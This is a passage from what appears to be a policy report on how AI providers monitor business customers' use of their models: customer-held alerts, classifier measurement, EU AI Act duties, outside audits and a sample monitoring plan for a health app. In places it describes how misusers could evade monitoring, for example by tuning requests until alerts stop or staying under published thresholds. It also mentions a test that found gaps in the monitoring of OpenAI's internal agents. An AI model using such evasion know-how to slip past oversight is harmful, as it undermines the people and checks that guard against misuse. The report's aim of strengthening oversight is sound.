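| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | Customer, in the version previewed in August | Alert category and severity | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | No customer keys mentioned | Flagged content | OpenAI's staff |

OpenAI's exception for images of suspected child abuse applies even under PSP, so its staff may still review those.

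### The customer's staff as reviewers

A bank's security team can investigate a flagged conversation in ways that Anthropic's reviewers can't. It can check which employee was using the API key, ask the employee's manager about the project and see what happened on the network afterwards. If the alert concerns an apparent attack on the bank's own servers, the team may discover within minutes that it was a security test the bank had ordered. The team can also read merger documents or client files that an outsider couldn't legally see.

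The customer's staff may also read a larger share of the alerts than the provider's staff could. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software detects 60% of harmful uses and reviewers recognise 80% of those they read. If the provider's staff have time for only 5% of the alerts, they will find 2.4% of the harmful uses, whereas customers who read 80% of their own alerts would find about 38%. If some customers are complicit and ignore every alert, customers would still find more overall unless the complicit ones account for at least about 94% of the harmful use. The example leaves out that a provider would try to review the most dangerous alerts first. Still, it suggests that removing the provider's reviewers could increase the amount of misuse found, provided customers read their alerts.

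Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has a security team that works around the clock, but a smaller company might have someone check the queue only once a week. In its September announcement, Anthropic sets no deadline for reading alerts and doesn't ask customers to report what they find.

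Splitting the queue between customers also gives most reviewers no practice at recognizing real cases. If 1,000 customers each receive 10 alerts a month, and all 50 real cases among those 10,000 alerts are at five customers, staff at each of the other 995 will read 120 alerts a year and never see a real case. They may reasonably conclude that the software is useless and stop looking, and then miss the alerts if someone steals their key. A central team that read only a tenth of the alerts would see about five real cases a month and learn what they look like.

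The design works best when the customer is the victim. A company whose key has been stolen wants to know, and it can cancel the key immediately. When the offender is an employee, the company usually has good reason to act, though it may prefer to do so without telling anyone. Its interests are more mixed when the offender is a paying end user.

If the customer is the offender, alerts about the misuse go to the customer. The French agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites would have reviewed the alerts about its own propaganda. Such a company might use the alerts to adjust its methods until they no longer triggered any. It would also control the stored evidence. If it deleted the records or withdrew the encryption keys, the provider would presumably notice and cut off its access, but the text might be lost.

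Both companies try to limit this risk by restricting who is eligible. Anthropic worked on EFS mainly with banks, telecoms companies, law firms and similar businesses, which have a lot to lose from a scandal and are inspected by regulators. A fraudulent dating-app studio would probably not qualify under its own name, but it could still buy access through a company that does qualify.

### What still reaches the provider

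Even when its own staff don't review customers' use, a provider can still use real-time classifiers to block openly dangerous requests before the model answers. This is a good defence against crude misuse, but the classifiers mostly judge requests one at a time, and the new monitoring systems exist because some misuse gets past them.

OpenAI's signal is more useful against a complicit customer. If an account keeps producing severe alerts about cyberattacks and its owner does nothing, OpenAI can suspend the account without reading any of its content. Anthropic hasn't announced an equivalent signal for EFS. It may well be able to count its direct customers' Safety Cases, since it runs the monitoring software for them, but its announcement says only that the flags go to the customer.

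Acting on a category and a severity score can also hurt innocent customers. A security company testing a client's network with permission might produce the same alerts as a criminal. OpenAI lets customers share content to appeal a decision or explain legitimate work. This should be easy for the security company, but it could be hardest for the customers who most need confidentiality. A law firm, for example, may need its client's consent to disclose the conversation that would clear it, and the client may refuse.

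These designs hinder investigators more than classifiers. OpenAI's staff connected one group of ChatGPT accounts to known attackers partly by recognising similarities in the code the accounts had requested. They couldn't have done that with only a signal labelled "cyber, high severity". It's also unclear whether the software can make such connections between companies, because Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" in EFS but doesn't specify whether it may compare accounts that belong to different customers. If a thief used keys stolen from five banks, each bank's storage would hold only part of the record of the campaign.

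### Measuring a classifier without reading its flags

With the new systems, the customer learns which alerts were right but doesn't have to tell the provider. The provider's engineers therefore lose confirmed cases they could have used to improve the classifier.

Appeals are a biased sample, so they won't replace those cases. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. Customers appeal 200 of the false alarms, and offenders appeal five of the real cases, hoping to be cleared. The provider reads 205 conversations and finds five harmful ones, a precision of 2.4%, when the true figure is 10%. An engineer who relied on the appeals would probably make the software raise too few alerts.

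The provider can still test the software on consumer conversations and ordinary business traffic, where its staff may read flags, and on test campaigns planted in its own accounts. Those results may not carry over to a bank, whose staff routinely write about fraud and stolen passwords for legitimate reasons. A simpler remedy would be for customers to mark each alert "real", "false" or "unsure" and send that verdict back to the provider. This would reveal almost nothing confidential and would let the provider estimate precision, at least among customers who answered honestly.

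PSP and EFS are a clear improvement in monitoring over ordinary ZDR, under which the provider's staff read little or nothing and no software looked for patterns over time. They lack the independent human check that the June rule provided by letting trained reviewers read flagged content from every customer of the most capable models. But for a law firm that would have refused to use Fable under that rule, the alternative was an older model with ordinary ZDR, or a competitor's model.

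### Trusting software that nobody can watch

Customers also have to trust the provider's claim that only software reads their data. Encryption protects a stored conversation, but a monitoring program has to decrypt it to analyse it, and the text is then readable on some computer. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers PSP entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. He also says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some data, and that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

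Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, according to the published descriptions, Anthropic now leaves both the case and the alert with the customer, so it keeps less than OpenAI does.

OpenAI is working on a technical answer to the problem of verification. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company began piloting Private Inference with a small group of customers. The model runs inside isolated hardware that keeps prompts and responses encrypted during processing, so that OpenAI can't see them. The method relies on *remote attestation*, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of the software it is running, which a customer can check before sending anything.

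Attestation can prove which program is reading the data, but not that the program is good at detecting misuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward because a safety team wants to change its classifiers within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, but each change produces a program that customers haven't yet checked.

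### What the companies have published about performance

Neither company's announcement gives figures for how well its system works, such as sensitivity, false-alarm rate or number of alerts, and neither compares its system with human review. According to CX Today, Anthropic called EFS "state-of-the-art" at preventing adversarial use, but it gave no measurement to support the claim. The customers Anthropic quotes praise their control over data and keys, but none describes an attack that the system caught. Several of them had helped to design it.

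For EFS, this is partly because the public beta is less than two weeks old. Either company could run a test without waiting for real attacks. It could write 100 campaigns, some split between accounts and some spread over several weeks, run them through a willing customer's system, and publish how many produced an alert. It could also report how many of those alerts the customer's staff opened and how long they took.

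## What effective oversight of deployments would require

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose whether to publish tests of their new monitoring systems. Most safeguards that would address the failures described so far, such as random samples and checks on who is buying access, are also voluntary. Some outside groups want to make such safeguards compulsory, and the European Union has begun to do so.

### A review of six developers' rules

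The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) looks at products that customers build on a developer's model. Staff at this progressive think tank in Washington read the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta to see whether the six companies had adopted recommendations the think tank made in February 2024. The report cites a document dated 16 September 2024, so it was finished on or after that date.

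None of the six had made the changes. All offered tools for filtering prompts and outputs, but customers could generally leave the filters off. Only Microsoft reviewed customers before letting them weaken its abuse monitoring. It used a form with detailed questions and a list of seven acceptable uses.

Complaints about customers' products also didn't reliably reach OpenAI. ChatGPT users could report a bad answer directly to OpenAI. People who used My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had built on OpenAI's technology, reported bad answers to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require Snapchat to pass the reports on. A customer that is breaking the provider's rules has no reason to forward complaints about itself. OpenAI did have a public feedback form, but a Snapchat user would have had to know that the chatbot used OpenAI's model and then find the form.

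The Center for American Progress prioritized four changes. End users should be able to complain to the provider as well as to the customer. Providers should turn content filters on by default and require customers to use them. They should publish reports in a standard format on how common each kind of violation is and what action they took against customers and end users. They should write clearer safety instructions, because customers had to piece the rules together from help forums, technical references and legal pages.

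The review is good evidence of what developers required on paper, but it didn't test what they enforced, and it's more than two years old. Much of the criticism still seems fair, because although Anthropic now publishes ban totals, they don't separate businesses from consumers, and OpenAI's safety identifiers are still optional.

Meeting the request for figures on how common violations are would require random samples of business traffic, which Microsoft's rules and ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) don't let staff read.

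Two of the think tank's staff, Shahi and Conner (2024), took a stricter position in a comment to NIST, the American standards agency. They argued that companies should not offer API access, paid or free, unless they can effectively monitor deployments, investigate them and cut them off. They also called for third-party audits. Read literally, the condition on API access would rule out ordinary ZDR. It would be easier to meet if the customer or an auditor could do the investigating.

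### What European law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models and another for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its terms differ from those in this report. Under the Act, a business that builds a product on GPT or Claude and sells it under its own name is also a "provider", but of a system rather than a model. A company that uses the product in its work is a "deployer".

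Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that come from the model's use, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one voluntary way to comply. Its chairs wrote that they drafted its safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

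Companies that sign the code promise "appropriate" monitoring after a model's release. The code lists eleven example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of public forums, privacy-preserving logs, and records of breaches of the model's use restrictions. Signatories must consider these examples, but they don't have to use any particular one.

A signatory that runs its own product on its model must monitor the model as part of that product. The code has no equivalent rule for products that customers build. A signatory must be able to describe how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". OpenAI would therefore have to monitor its model inside ChatGPT, but it could meet this part of the code while knowing very little about the hardware chain's assistant.

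The code also sets deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident. They closely match those for high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Incident | Code, for developers of the most advanced models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
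| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that monitors less will tend to find out later, though the code requires signatories to check police reports, the news, social media and incident databases. The deadlines also apply only after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI had banned a user like Jesse Van Rootselaar in Europe, the ban would not have triggered a deadline, because nobody had yet come to harm.

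A final report has to include a root cause analysis, with the inputs that led the model to produce the harmful output. This is difficult if the company deleted those inputs after 30 days or never kept them. According to the code's recitals, such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. But the company has to provide details only to the best of its knowledge, and the code doesn't set a minimum period for keeping ordinary conversations.

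### What the law requires of customers

For high-risk systems, the business that sells the product must do most of the work. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Companies that use the system must also monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the seller and the authorities about risks and incidents, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The customer's side may therefore have to keep records several times longer than a model provider keeps ordinary API traffic.

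These rules have been delayed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which could recommend sample sizes, though the article doesn't require this. Police mistakes can put people in prison, but the monitoring duty excludes police forces' sensitive operational data.

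California and New York have narrower laws. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws are about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so a fraudulent dating app would normally fall outside them.

None of these European or American rules sets a sample size or requires a provider to measure its coverage or inspect its customers. The table compares each of the main requirements that the earlier evidence suggests with the nearest European rule.

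| Requirement | A failure it addresses | Nearest rule in the AI Act or the code |
|---|---|---|
| Know the customer and its product | A dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers | Vetting API users is one suggested option |
| Conditions before launch | The studio's users thought they were talking to people | Duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Random samples beside flagged ones | Flags can't reveal what the classifier missed | General monitoring duty, no sample required |
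| Planted tests of the whole chain | Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months on contractor platforms | Safeguards must withstand attack; no test of reviewers |
| Linking activity across accounts | OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account | None |
| Thresholds and deadlines for acting | OpenAI's staff had to judge what counted as "imminent" | Deadlines for reporting harm that has occurred |
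| Channels for outside reports | My AI's users complained only to Snapchat | Signatories must tell outsiders about reporting channels |
| Published denominators | Ban totals don't show how much staff examined | None for business traffic |
| Independent checks | Nobody has published tests of the new monitoring systems | Outside evaluators test the model |

Some of these measures would take little work. Planting a test message in every source of traffic each week would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days, because the message there would not have been flagged.

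Checking every customer before launch is expensive. If a provider has 10,000 customers and a proper review takes four hours, reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people working for a year. If 5% of those customers had products that give health advice, offer companionship or serve children, one or two people could review just that group in a year. A customer could avoid review by describing its companionship app as a writing tool, so the provider would also need to compare descriptions with actual traffic.

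### Letting outsiders look

Independent reviewers can test the model, study how people use it, or test the provider's monitoring, and each requires a different kind of access.

Testing the model is the most established form of outside oversight. Signatories to the EU code must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These commitments partly address a complaint in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, which reports that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research and that more than 350 people had signed an open letter asking for legal protection. A consumer group that tests the hardware chain's assistant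 on its own initiative probably wouldn't benefit, because the code's protections apply to evaluators to whom the developer has given access.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published in August 2026, reports the results of a pilot in which outside researchers studied real use of Claude. They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers used the system formerly called Clio, which showed them only clusters of conversations, not individual ones.

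The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. Anthropic could review the groups' work for privacy problems, confidential information, errors and material that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed the company.

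The pilot covered no business traffic because it excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic also chose the three groups, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on what data to share. It altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group because they described how users had got around its safeguards. Those changes are sensible in a public data release, but an auditor checking Anthropic's monitoring would want to see those clusters first.

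The researchers also had trouble checking Claude's answers. Anthropic's staff can refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, and Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about harm from a question that makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will name one even in conversations where it behaved well.

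To test the tool's privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to prevent this by requiring many more users per cluster. That will protect users but make the tool worse for oversight, because rare kinds of misuse will be even less likely to appear.

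The third kind of check, which tests the monitoring itself, is newer. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, after testing it with the company's cooperation. A similar test of how a provider monitors its customers would answer more of the questions raised here than another study of how people use chatbots.

### Objections, and requirements that conflict

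Lawyers, doctors and banks object that they have no right to show outsiders their clients' confidential information. Customer-held monitoring meets much of this objection, because an outsider can learn how many planted cases the customer's staff caught without having to read any real conversations. If the customer itself is misusing the model, someone independent needs the right to read a few conversations, under the same duty of confidentiality as the professionals involved. Hospital inspectors and financial auditors already read confidential records on these terms.

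Linking accounts creates a harder privacy problem. If every customer converted email addresses into identifiers in the same way, a provider could spot an offender who moves from one app to another. But it could also see that the same person uses a debt adviser, a fertility tracker and an app for recovering alcoholics, and it can't have the first ability without the second. The least intrusive compromise is to link a person's accounts only within one customer's product, unless there is already strong evidence of serious harm, and accept that some offenders will escape detection by switching apps.

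Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. The Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). That is 8% to 13% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €300,000, but trivial for a bank. Small firms may also have to produce evidence they don't normally keep. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that to prove human oversight, a company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened, because an organisational chart is not enough.

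Random sampling is particularly unfair to small customers because the required sample size barely depends on the total number of conversations. An app with 5,000 conversations a month needs almost as large a sample as one with 5 million. A provider could instead pool many small customers into one sample. Reading 3,000 conversations from 500 apps would give a useful estimate of how often the group breaks the rules, but six conversations per app would be too few to identify which app is breaking them.

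Customers may also not want the provider to decide which lawful businesses can operate. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products that compete with some of their customers', so a detailed description of an unreleased app is commercially valuable to them. Their classifiers also stop some legitimate work. Published criteria, reasons for each decision and an appeal to somebody outside the company would all help. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* describes a channel for businesses that build on a model. But it handles complaints that a developer has broken its duties under the AI Act, and an unfair suspension wouldn't necessarily count.

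Publishing detailed criteria also helps offenders. If a provider announces that three severe alerts in a week lead to an investigation, a careful fraudster will stop at two. The provider could publish its principles and deadlines, give the exact numbers only to an auditor, and change those numbers from time to time.

The last objection to strict monitoring is that it will drive people to models that nobody monitors, and some offenders will certainly leave. Shahi and Conner acknowledged that it was unclear how Meta could enforce its rules on a model that people download. But strict monitoring may still catch more offenders overall. Suppose weak monitoring catches 10 of 100 offenders, while strict monitoring drives away 30 and catches 40% of the remaining 70. Strict monitoring then catches 28, and the 30 who left may have to use a less capable model.

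People who want to misuse a hosted model lose nothing by switching to a downloadable one that is just as good for their purpose. Strict monitoring then inconveniences the provider's honest customers for a smaller benefit, so it is easiest to justify for abilities that only the best hosted models have. The EU code already applies this reasoning to security, by waiving its requirements for protecting a model from theft if a more capable one is available to download.

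### A plan for a health-advice app

A hypothetical company with 12 employees runs an app that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The app uses a provider's model through the API and handles 200,000 conversations a month. The most likely harm is careless advice, such as a wrong dose for a child. Some users may be in crisis, and a few may want to know how to poison somebody. The figures in this plan are invented, but the statistical rules behind them are real.

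The app's company keeps the conversations in its own storage, and the provider's staff don't read them. The work is divided as follows.

| Task | Customer | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Describes the product and its users, names a reviewer, and runs 200 test questions | Checks the description and turns filters on by default | Writes 50 of the test questions |
| Random samples | A clinician reads 300 conversations a month | Receives totals | Rereads 50 every quarter |
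| Alerts | Opens severe ones within 24 hours and others within five working days | Receives category, severity and the customer's verdict | Rereads 50 alerts a year that the customer marked false |
| Repeat offenders | Sends hashed identifiers and blocks offenders | Links requests within the app | Plants some cases across several accounts |
| Complaints | Puts a report button beside every answer | Receives the category of each complaint and looks for patterns | Sends test complaints |
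| Planted cases | One manager knows the test is running | One manager knows the test is running | Sends 100 a year |
| Results | Supplies the counts | Supplies the counts | Publishes them every year |

Each month, the clinician reads 200 conversations from all traffic and another 100 from a riskier group of about 10,000, which software flags for mentioning children's doses, pregnancy or suicide. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If the clinician finds no dangerous advice in the main sample for a year, then by the 3/n rule there could still be up to 250 dangerous conversations a month in the whole app. The extra 100 are worth reading because a year without dangerous advice in that sample would put the limit for the riskier group at about 25 a month.

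The auditor checks the clinician's judgement by rereading 50 of the conversations each quarter without knowing the original verdicts. The auditor has medical training and a duty of confidentiality. The provider pays the fee so that the app's company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The provider also has an interest in a good result, so neither company should choose the auditor alone.

The planted cases test the remaining steps of the review. Suppose the software flags 70 of the 100 planted cases, the customer's staff open 60 of those in time, and they recognise 54. Coverage is then 54%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Faster and better reviewers could raise it to 70% at most, so the provider should improve the software first. The auditor keeps a list of the planted cases, and staff must check with the auditor before they call the police about anyone. This check has to be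 available day and night so that it doesn't delay the response to a real emergency.

A person in crisis can't wait 24 hours for a reviewer, so the app shows emergency numbers as soon as its software detects a likely crisis. A reviewer later checks whether that worked.

If the software raises 250 alerts a month and each takes ten minutes, staff spend about 42 hours a month on them. If a clinician costs €70 an hour and other staff cost €35, the company spends about €38,500 a year on the reading, or 1.6 cents per conversation. An app with a hundredth of the traffic would have far fewer alerts, but its clinician would still cost €21,000 a year. The provider might let an app that small read a sample each quarter instead, and accept a less certain result.

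At first, the contract would have to include most of this plan. If the app diagnoses illness or recommends treatment, it may count as a medical device in Europe, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products don't start until August 2028. Even then, Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting incidents.

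The contract also sets out what happens when the customer doesn't review alerts properly. If the customer misses the deadline for a severe alert, the provider contacts the named reviewer the same day. After a second missed deadline within a month, the provider turns off answers about doses but leaves the rest of the app running, since some users may depend on it. If the customer marks nearly every severe alert as false, the auditor rereads a sample of them. If 10% of those verdicts were wrong, rereading 50 would give a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. The customer can appeal to the auditor before the provider closes the account, unless the provider has evidence that someone is in immediate danger.
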